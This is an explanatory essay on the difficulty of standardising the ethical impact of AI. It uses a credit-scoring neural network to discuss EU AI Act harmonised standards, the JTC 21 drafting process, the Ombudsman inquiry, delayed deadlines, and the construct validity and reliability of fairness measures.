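# Why it is hard to standardise the ethical impact of AI systems

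## What a standard needs, and why ethical impact does not easily supply it

A technical standard is a written agreement on a repeatable way of describing, making, testing or managing something. Standards fix the dimensions of paper, the shape of plugs and the way a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. Standards bodies now also write them for artificial intelligence. Goodman (2023), in *Thinking Outside the Technical Standardisation Box*, put the number of AI standards already out or in preparation at more than 300. Governments want some of these to cover a system's ethical impact, meaning its effect on people's rights, interests and values, as distinct from its technical performance. This has proved hard because ethical impact has no agreed unit, it changes with where people use the system, and different people value it differently.

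*Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". HZN adds that a standard should draw on the settled results of science, technology and experience, and that a technical specification should, where appropriate, include the procedure for checking whether a product meets the requirements. Both conditions are easy to accept for electrical plugs, but it is much less clear what the settled science of dignity would be, or what procedure would detect a lack of it.

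Standards also differ in what they specify. HZN's *Types of standards* distinguishes eight kinds, of which four matter here. A terminology standard defines words. A testing standard specifies a test method, including matters such as sampling and statistics. A product standard sets out what a product must achieve to be fit for its purpose, so performance levels normally belong there. A process standard sets requirements for a process. In AI this is often a management process, so the requirements cover who in an organisation must assess what, and which records they must keep. ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI impact assessment, is a standard of this kind. A company can fully comply with a process standard and still sell a product that harms people.

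### The strength of a steel bar

For a requirement that works, take the tensile strength of a steel bar, which is roughly how hard one can pull on it before it gives way. A laboratory grips a test piece in a machine, pulls until it breaks and records the force. The definition is the maximum force divided by the original cross-sectional area:

R_m = F_m / S_o

With the force in newtons and the area in square millimetres, the result is in megapascals. ISO's *Metallic materials — Tensile testing* (2019) sets out the procedure, covering the shape of the test piece, the grips, the accuracy of the apparatus and the speed of pulling. Speed matters because some metals give different results when pulled faster. ISO allows two ways of controlling the speed and strongly recommends one, since laboratories often do not know how sensitive their material is to it.

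A standard also needs a way to estimate measurement error. ISO's *Measurement uncertainties in mechanical tests on metallic materials* (2024) sets out how a laboratory lists everything that could disturb the result (the test piece, the machine, the surroundings, the procedure), estimates each contribution and combines them. The laboratory then reports a value plus or minus an uncertainty, usually at a confidence level of about 95%. The test method does not include a pass mark, so the required strength has to come from a product standard or from the engineer who knows what the bar must hold up.

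A measurable requirement therefore has a definition, a procedure, a unit, a known error and a pass mark. Even for steel, these involve convention and uncertainty. "Strength" can mean several quantities. A common one, proof strength, is the stress at which the bar has stretched permanently by 0.2%, a figure that somebody had to choose. ISO also warns that its error calculation covers only the machine's sensors over a short time. It leaves out misalignment and mistakes in procedure, and a comparison between several laboratories gives a more realistic figure. Still, two laboratories that disagree about a bar can usually find out why, and the choice between 0.2% and 0.3% does not affect anyone's rights.

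### A neural network that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank uses a neural network, a common type of system, to score people who apply for a loan. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts, repayment history and perhaps spending from a current account. The network estimates how likely the person is to repay, and the bank refuses everyone who scores below a certain point. The EU's 2024 AI Act classes systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. According to a recital of the Act, this is because such scores decide who gets access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may continue old patterns of discrimination or create new ones.

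A neural network is a computational model made of many simple processing elements called artificial neurons. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) adds that together they "can exhibit complex global behaviour". Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In a deep network, the neurons are arranged in many layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The developer chooses the goal and the data but does not set the weights by hand. During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores for past borrowers with those borrowers' repayment records, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The rule that emerges is stored as a very long list of numbers, with no line that reads "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income".

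An AI system may not learn the rule its developer had in mind. Goodman retells a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which many research groups built tools to detect the disease in adults. Their examples of patients without COVID-19 came from children, so the tools learned to recognise children instead of the disease.

Someone who wanted to standardise the ethical impact of the bank's network might start with four problems. The bank may turn away a person who would have repaid, which is a wrongful refusal. It may treat groups unequally, for instance by refusing good applicants from one group more often than good applicants from another. It may reduce applicants' privacy by collecting or inferring more about them than they would wish. And it may make a decision that nobody can explain, because neither the applicant nor the bank's staff can find out what most affected the score.

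### What "intangible" can mean

The word "intangible" covers several complaints about impacts like these, and the complaints call for different responses. People often call such impacts intangible and conclude that no standard can cover them.

One difficulty is that ethical impact has no unit of measurement. Strength can be measured in megapascals, but unfairness has no equivalent. The bank can count its refusals, but that count doesn't measure injustice, and anyone who wants to measure injustice has to choose some observable quantity to stand in for it. The EU research project SHERPA complained in its *AI Impact Assessment* that "there is no agreed way to measure and compare different consequences". Measuring consequences and comparing them are separate tasks.

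Another difficulty is that the ethical impact of an AI system depends on its users and setting as well as on the system itself. A steel bar keeps its strength when it is moved to another town, but the same credit-scoring network affects applicants who have five other lenders nearby differently from applicants who have none. Its impact also depends on whether the loan officer reviews refusals or accepts them without checking. Steel tests deal with a milder version of this problem by fixing the test conditions. An AI standard can do the same, but the result then holds only for those conditions. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, concedes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Accuracy is one of the easier properties to quantify,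 so dignity would probably be harder to standardise.

Impacts may also be delayed, thinly spread or hidden. A loan refusal today can leave someone without a flat next year. A small disadvantage across a hundred thousand applicants does not show in any one file. Wrongful refusals are the hardest to count, because identifying one requires knowing what would otherwise have happened. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

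Finally, people disagree about what counts as harm. Some applicants would find it intrusive for a lender to look through their spending history, while others would think it fair in return for a cheaper loan. Some people think that refusing an applicant without giving reasons wrongs them, even when the refusal is correct.

The late and hidden effects are a hard but familiar kind of measurement problem. The bank could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays, if it were willing to bear the losses. Dependence on the setting is also mostly a problem of measurement, although somebody has to decide which settings count. The disagreement about harm is a problem of value, and no amount of data will settle it. The missing unit is a problem of both measurement and value, because choosing a quantity to stand for fairness involves a moral choice as well as technical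 work. SHERPA recommended that public funders pay for research into better measures. That should help with measurement, but it is harder to see how research could establish how much loss of privacy a cheaper loan is worth.

Goodman, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, calls such matters "hard normative questions", meaning trade-offs between competing interests or choices between readings of a contested concept. Hardly anyone disputes that a medical tool should work for patients of every background, but it is much more open to dispute what counts as a sufficiently representative dataset and how much intrusion into privacy is acceptable to get one. The bank has the same problem, because it may need to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether its network treats ethnic groups alike. EU lawmakers have settled part of this question politically, not by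 measurement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exceptionally allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only if other data will not do the job, and it requires them to delete the data afterwards.

Tess Buckley of the trade association techUK, in Computer Weekly's *How standards and assurance are making responsible AI achievable*, describes organisations that treat ethical AI as a practical engineering challenge with measurable outcomes, using fairness metrics, regular bias audits and standard forms of documentation. This seems right for the measurement half of the problem. A bank that calculates its refusal rates by group every month knows much more than one that only publishes principles. But someone still has to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The consumer organisation ANEC would keep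 that decision away from standards committees. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it wants standardisation to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions". This works as long as the political decisions are precise enough for standards to follow.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers already distinguish between hazards, harms and risks. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Harm is the adverse effect that people experience, and risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If the bank trains its network on records that describe one group of borrowers badly, that is a hazard. A member of the group who would have repaid but goes without a loan has suffered a harm. The risk depends on how often this happens and how badly it affects people. This old definition of risk appears under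 *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, and lawmakers adopted it in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act.

The formula carries over to AI quite well, but the traditional meaning of "harm" does not. ISO/IEC define it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, which excludes most of the bank's list. The examples under *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia are electric shock, crushing, cutting, poison, fire and drowning. Severity is also slanted towards physical harm. The UK's product safety office, OPSS, describes an EU scheme with four grades of severity, which depend on such things as whether the victim can recover. The grades run from an injury that needs only first aid to lasting damage to health or death, so none of them fits a refused loan.

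"Risk" has a second official meaning. ISO/IEC's overview defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. JRC observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the AI, whereas the AI Act is about dangers to individuals. For the bank, the main risk is a borrower who defaults. Wrongly refusing some good applicants from a small minority may cost it very little. Two assessors who agree on the facts could therefore rate the same network differently, one as low-risk and the other as high-risk.

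### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Some standards carry legal weight in the EU. Goodman explains that since the 1980s, EU lawmakers have written only the essential requirements into many product laws and left the technical detail to private European standardisation organisations. The Commission requests a standard, the organisations draft it, and if the Commission approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow a harmonised standard cited there receive a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may comply in another way, but Goodman calls the standard the "easiest and safest route". Article 40 of the EU AI Act extends this arrangement to high-risk AI systems.

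In the loan example, the duties fall on the provider, which develops the network and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which is the bank that uses it. One firm can be both. A provider that follows the harmonised standards will find the conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that the product meets its requirements, much easier. According to an introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, deployers that evaluate people's creditworthiness must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use the system. These rules will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers delayed them by sixteen months, partly because the standards were late.

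For the presumption to mean anything, someone must be able to check whether a provider has followed the standard. JRC points out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot confer it. Goodman notes that the arrangement has worked for toys and explosives, where the dangers are mostly physical, but expects it to work less well for AI, because risks to fundamental rights are harder to quantify and more open to interpretation. A provider cannot verify compliance with a vague clause about fairness, but to write a precise one, the drafting committee must answer a moral question that the law left open. ISO/IEC avoided this choice in their overview of trustworthiness by declaring levels of trustworthiness out of scope, which they could do because the document is a survey. For accuracy, JRC suggests a compromise in which the provider picks the metrics and thresholds and the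 standard requires it to show that they are appropriate. The same approach to fairness would leave the provider to answer the moral question.

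## Agreeing which values to protect, and who decides

Anyone testing the bank's credit-scoring network for its ethical impact first needs a list of the values at stake and a definition of each. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public-private initiatives had published principles for AI, many of them similar. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reaches its results). It is much harder to say what these principles require of a particular system than to list them.

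### Shared principles, different meanings

Mittelstadt doesn't think the similarity of the lists is very reassuring. People with very different interests write them, and to find common ground they choose words abstract enough for everyone to accept. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. They have several conflicting meanings, and which one a person holds depends on their political and philosophical beliefs. The conflict only becomes visible when someone turns the word into a requirement.

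Suppose two directors of the bank both vote for fairness. One means that two applicants with the same finances should get the same decision. The other means that the bank should make allowances for people who have short credit histories because their families could not get credit. When an engineer asks whether the network may use the length of an applicant's credit history, the directors give opposite answers, so their agreement on fairness doesn't help the engineer.

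Mittelstadt also argues that consensus on a principle does not justify the detailed rules that people later derive from it. Someone has to turn the principle into a mid-level norm and then into a low-level requirement, and each step involves a moral choice that needs its own justification. This is especially awkward for standards, because a useful standard consists mostly of low-level requirements.

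Medicine has similar principles and seems to apply them successfully. Mittelstadt argues that this is because doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient legal duties. They also have a long professional history, and institutions such as ethics committees and licensing boards that apply the principles to cases and punish misconduct. In daily practice, doctors mostly follow institutional policies and precedents and rarely consult the high-level principles. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, have no patient whose interests come first, and often never see the people their systems affect. Companies and the developers they employ owe their main duties to shareholders.

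Mittelstadt's argument is partly out of date. It predates the AI Act, and it allowed that a legal framework with clear duties towards affected people would make a difference. The Act does impose duties and fines, but it still relies on words such as "appropriate", so people can still disagree about what it requires. Mittelstadt concedes that vague wording is also useful, because it lets people adapt a principle to the setting. If medicine is a guide, meanings settle gradually as institutions decide individual cases, but a standards committee has to write its clauses before most of the cases have arisen.

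### Countries that rank the same rights differently

Agreeing on values is harder when a standard is meant to apply worldwide. There is a good case for a single ethical standard, because international standards are supposed to reduce barriers to trade and AI services cross borders more easily than physical goods. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) examines whether human rights agreements could supply the content of such a standard. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the obvious candidate, because nearly every later agreement refers to it.

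Lewis and colleagues worry less about people who reject human rights altogether than about people who accept them but rank them differently. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Singapore's delegation criticised the Universal Declaration as ethnocentric. Asian governments had agreed in their regional declaration that human rights are universal, but they wanted each region's history, culture and religion taken into account. Advocates of "Asian values" tended to put the community before the individual, and economic and social rights before civil and political ones. Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, also puts relationships before the individual.

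Two countries might agree that privacy and access to credit both matter, but disagree about what data an AI system may use to assess borrowers. In one country, many poor people have no credit record, so its delegates would allow the system to use phone bills and spending data to help these people borrow. The other country's delegates would forbid it. A drafting committee could side with one country, leave the point out or allow national variations. If it allows variations, the same system would pass in one country and fail in the other, which defeats much of the purpose of an international standard.

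It is also hard to know what a country's people value. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the Chinese social credit system, which critics see as a threat to freedom, while the government stresses its benefits to society. Media reports describe public support for the system, but the researchers say it is unclear whether that support reflects a communitarian outlook or a reluctance to criticise the government. A committee that hears only from national delegations would have the same difficulty.

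The best-known attempts at a common basis also had gaps. Lewis and colleagues point out that the EU expert group based its guidelines on the EU's fundamental rights but omitted solidarity, which covers collective action at work. IEEE, the international engineers' association, admitted that its *Ethically Aligned Design* might lean towards Western ethics. It named other traditions, including Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto, but didn't explain what to do when they conflict.

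Lewis and colleagues also sorted the statements in these two documents and in the OECD's AI recommendations by ISO's drafting rules, which assign different verbs to requirements, recommendations and permissions. The documents differed in style, and the IEEE and EU texts were also internally inconsistent. Some statements seemed to tell the reader to do something but used none of the usual words for an instruction. This matters to anyone turning the documents into a standard, because an auditor can check whether an organisation has done what it "shall" do, but can't do much with a statement that begins "it is important that".

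The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard and the Act had fundamentally different aims and meant different things by "risk", so it asked for a new European quality management standard that would fit the Act.

### Four ways of fixing the content

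Human rights law is probably the strongest starting point within a single jurisdiction. Elected governments have agreed to it, it already covers discrimination and privacy, and courts have spent decades interpreting it. Their rulings can give fairly precise answers to questions that a principle like "respect for autonomy" leaves open. In 2023, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

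However, human rights law mainly binds states, and private firms usually meet it through other legislation, such as data protection law. Most rights can also be limited. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. A court applies that test to a particular dispute, usually after the event and after hearing both sides. A committee writing a standard has to decide in advance what thousands of providers should do, often without knowing who will use their systems. The law can give the committee a good list of rights and some firm boundaries, but the committee still has to make many decisions within those boundaries.

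A more cautious option is to list the concerns and require nothing, as the 2022 technical report ISO/IEC TR 24368 does. It surveys ethical and societal concerns about AI, such as accountability, fairness, privacy and human control, and describes methods for dealing with them. It explicitly does not advocate any particular set of values. Countries that rank rights differently can all accept such a document, and a team that reads it may notice a problem it would otherwise have missed. But the bank could read the report and change nothing without contradicting it. Because it contains no requirements, the report also cannot support a presumption of conformity.

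Another option is to standardise how a project identifies its values without prescribing which ones. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. The team first describes how the system would work in practice and whom it would affect, including people who never use it. For the bank, the people affected would include applicants, loan officers and perhaps relatives whose finances appear in an applicant's account.

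To find out what these people value, the team asks them, or others who can represent them, about the benefits and harms they expect, the system's effect on people's character, and the duties it might breach. These questions come from utilitarian, virtue and duty ethics, and the team can add a tradition that matters locally. It groups the answers under core values and ranks those values, and the organisation's management has to endorse the ranking. The team then turns the values into what IEEE calls ethical value requirements. An applicant's wish "not to be dismissed by a machine" might become a requirement that a trained officer reviews every refusal within five days. The team looks for ways the design could fail to meet each requirement and changes the design to reduce that risk. Throughout the project, it keeps records and tells stakeholders how it has dealt with their concerns.

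This approach adapts to the setting better than a central list can. A committee in Brussels would be unlikely to think of the relatives in the bank statements. But the result depends heavily on whom the team invites and how it ranks their answers. Two banks could both follow IEEE 7000 properly, interview different people and end up with different requirements for nearly identical networks. A regulator could confirm that each bank had followed the steps but would struggle to tell which network treated people better. The bank's management also approves the priorities, although it has an interest in the outcome.

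The last option is to let the provider choose. Providers know their systems, and technology changes faster than committees work. For accuracy, JRC suggested that a standard could require the provider to justify its choice. For contested values, this is close to what Mittelstadt complained about, with developers specifying the concepts "as they see fit". For example, a credit-scoring firm's customers are the banks, which want few defaults, and not the applicants they reject. Requiring the firm to publish its reasons would help by letting others criticise them, but it would not give those critics any say in the choice.

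The EU's drafting rules don't allow much of this freedom. The European Commission reviews finished harmonised standards against a checklist agreed with the standards bodies. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, and it should avoid interpreting the legal requirements. These rules are sensible for a machine guard but hard to satisfy together for fairness, because a committee that may neither interpret the law nor leave the matter to the provider has few options. The committee faces this problem in its draft standard on bias.

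### How the European committee drafts and approves a standard

CEN and CENELEC, two recognised European standards organisations, set up the committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards, including the harmonised ones for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC consists of 34 national standards bodies (Euronews, 2025), and experts apply to take part through one of them (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Hundreds of experts are involved, and most of the drafting happens in working groups and smaller task groups.

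Standardisation aims for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Not everyone has to agree. This usually works for technical questions, where someone can run a test and opponents often give way. For questions of value, the outcome depends heavily on who counts as an important interest and who has the resources to keep opposing a clause through years of meetings.

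Once a draft is ready, CEN-CENELEC opens it to a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment through the national bodies. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies then normally hold a Formal Vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

The European Commission described who else takes part in JTC 21. Seven of its own officials were registered as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them or vote. Four organisations receive EU money to represent interests that might otherwise be missing: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.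 ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. Civil society groups such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part.

The share of the committee that comes from industry is harder to establish. The Commission holds no official figures, and the membership list on the committee's platform gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The inclusiveness task group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. That is a higher share than critics suggest, but it comes from a questionnaire, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A head count is also weak evidence of who has the time to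 write the text.

### Should engineers be making these choices?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate AI standardisation. A more basic objection is that people who know how to build AI systems have no special authority to decide how much unfairness or intrusion the public should accept. This would hold even if no expert had a stake in the outcome. For example, if a standards committee decides which groups a provider must compare when it checks a credit-scoring network for bias, it also decides that the provider need not look for disadvantage to other groups.

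Officials have accepted part of this. The European Commission (2025), in written answers to the campaign group, said that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, went further in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry in September 2025. She wrote that the standards bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also noted that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

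The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who understand the technology, many of whom work in industry, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It added that the public enquiry is open to everyone and that the Commission itself checks each standard before giving it legal effect. After that, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation that gives the standard its legal effect.

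In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission now reviews the drafts itself instead of relying on outside consultants, and its observers try to catch defects early.

This answers the objection better for some kinds of mistake than for others. The Commission compares a standard with the AI Act, so it should notice a clause that contradicts the Act or fails to cover a requirement. But if the Act permits two readings of fairness and the committee has picked one, the comparison gives no reason to reject it. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements, so a value judgement written as a technical clause can pass. The public enquiry could catch it, but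 only if affected people notice the draft, understand what the clause does and comment in time. By then, the experts have usually spent years on the text and will be reluctant to reopen it.

Funding narrows the gap a little. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover all their standardisation work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with how long and expensive the process is. They can argue their case in meetings, but the votes belong to the national bodies.

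### The Ombudsman's case

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about the Commission's role in AI standardisation. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare whom they represent, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests in the committee. It proposed rules similar to those that already cover such matters in the Commission's own expert groups.

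The European Commission resisted most of this. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose rules keep working documents within the cooperating bodies. Participants who use information from the meetings may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect and so are not yet part of EU law, which means the court ruling that gives the public access to harmonised standards does not cover them. It added that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the organisations' commercial interests, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 altogether.

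The last point seems right, since a committee that excluded everyone with an interest in AI would lose many of the people who know how to test it. But that is no reason to keep affiliations secret, because consultants could name their clients, as the complainant had asked, and still take part. The argument about drafts is correct about timing, but it means the public gains its right to read the text as law only after the committee has made its choices.

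Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no maladministration. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later.

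An independent investigator examined the Commission's oversight and found it adequate. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so its finding does not show that a standards committee should be the one to choose between interpretations of fairness. The investigator's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission has limited power over how two private organisations run their meetings.

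### Late standards and a postponed law

All this deliberation takes time, and the EU had allowed little of it. The Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the AI Act, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
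- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Fairness has no entry of its own, so committee members have to deal with it mainly under datasets and risk management. This may make it look more technical than it is.

CEN-CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Another change allows a draft that wins its enquiry vote to be published without a Formal Vote, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

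The shortcut weakens the Commission's reply to the critics, since that reply relies on consensus and on repeated chances to object. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that it could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. But a careful standard that arrives after the law applies is of little use to providers, who would have to guess what the law requires. Smith seems right to see a tension between speed and quality.

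Lawmakers eventually postponed the law's deadlines. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Union adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. For the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, employment and education, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

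The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, cites "the delayed preparation of standards" as a reason for the postponement. These standards were supposed to give providers technical solutions. The delay in private committees therefore helped to postpone legal protection for people who apply for loans or jobs.

The standards may still not be ready by the new dates. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case they are not finished in time. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission could also write its own "common specifications", which would confer a presumption of conformity, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to write any at that stage. The dates are now fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards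 exist. The provider of the bank's network might then have only the Commission's guidelines to follow, which do not confer that presumption.

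## Turning a value into something that can be measured

Suppose a standards committee agrees that a credit-scoring network should not wrongly refuse people. A tester still can't observe wrongful refusal directly, only things that seem related to it, such as appeals, complaints and repayments.

Social scientists have long faced the problem of measuring abstract qualities such as intelligence, democracy and social class. They call such a quality a construct, and they call the choice of observable quantities to represent it operationalisation. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this approach to AI and argues that many of the harms discussed in research on unfair systems come from a mismatch between the construct and the quantity developers used in its place.

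Even height involves some choices. Someone has to decide whether shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, standing height may be the wrong quantity altogether. There is also error, which Jacobs and Wallach write as:

measured height = true height + error

If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements gets closer to the true height. But on dating websites both men and women exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging a thousand profiles gives a wrong answer that looks precise. Errors that differ between groups are a particular problem for measures of ethical impact, because they can hide the inequality the tester is looking for.

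### Measuring wrongful refusal

The tester must first define the construct. "Wrongful" could mean that the applicant would have repaid, or that the bank relied on something it should have ignored, such as a postcode. Some research traditions require a single agreed meaning before measurement begins. Jacobs and Wallach think it is more practical to let people measure a contested construct as long as they state which meaning they chose. Suppose the tester chooses repayment.

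The next step is to find an indicator. The bank already records the share of refusals that it overturns on appeal, so this figure is cheap to collect and easy for an auditor to check. If the bank only overturns refusals that were wrongful, then:

share overturned = W × A × S

Here W is the share of refusals that were wrongful, A is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and S is the share of their appeals that succeed. The tester wants to know W but observes only the product of all three.

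Two groups might each receive 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrongful. In the first group, 40 of the wrongly refused people appeal. In the second, only 10 do, perhaps because the form is in a language they read badly. If half the appeals in each group succeed, the bank overturns 2% of refusals in the first group and 0.5% in the second. By this indicator, the network treats the first group four times as badly, although it wrongly refused the same number of people in both.

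### Seven kinds of validity

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and each gives the tester a different way to find what is wrong with the appeals figure.

Face validity means that the results look plausible. The appeals figure has reasonable face validity, since an officer who overturns a refusal has usually found a mistake. The check is subjective and proves little by itself, but a measure that fails it is unlikely to pass the others.

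A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. This depends partly on how contested the construct is, because no single figure can cover both meanings of "wrongful". It also depends on what the measure includes. The appeals figure leaves out everyone who gave up, and it partly reflects applicants' willingness to complain, which has nothing to do with the network. Finally, the way the components are combined should match how they relate to the construct. A simple count treats a refused mortgage and a refused store card as equal, which may be wrong if the construct is meant to reflect what people lose.

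To check convergent validity, the tester compares the figure with a measure already known to be sound. The trial loans suggested earlier, made to a random sample of applicants who would normally be refused, would provide one. If the branches where many of these applicants repay are also the branches that overturn many refusals, the appeals figure is at least tracking the right thing, even if it is much too low. The comparison can mislead if the other measure is flawed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, and the agreement would hide the mistake they share.

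Discriminant validity concerns whether the figure also captures some other construct. The appeals figure, for example, may mostly reflect education and free time. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case, investigated by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which US healthcare providers used a model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted the cost of care instead. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, although one would expect a high share given the large racial gaps in health in the US.

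A figure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to define or calculate it. For example, some people refused by the bank will borrow from another lender and repay. If the appeals figure tracks wrongful refusal, there should be more of these people wherever the figure is high. Hypothesis validity is similar, but it tests the figure against a broader claim that researchers already have reason to believe, such as that lenders wrongly refuse people with short credit histories more often. If the appeals figure showed no such pattern, the tester should suspect the figure before giving up the claim. The distinction between the two kinds of validity is not sharp, and some researchers merge them.

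Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. If the bank spends its improvement budget on groups with many successful appeals, it will neglect those who rarely appeal, and the measure will have left them worse off. For a standard, it seems right to count such effects as part of validity, because thousands of firms may act on the same number. Not everyone would agree, since a thermometer is no less accurate because someone misuses the reading.

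Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. This is awkward for a standard, which eventually has to produce a yes or a no. A committee could require the provider to present evidence on each of the seven aspects, and an auditor could easily check that the evidence exists, but deciding whether it is good enough would still require judgement.

### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which concerns measurements of the same thing at different times. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A statistical model based on his pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

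The UK's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's income by adding up the wages they received in a one-month period that began when they submitted their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught this by checking whether measured income stayed the same when the period began on a different day. A lender could easily make a similar mistake when measuring income.

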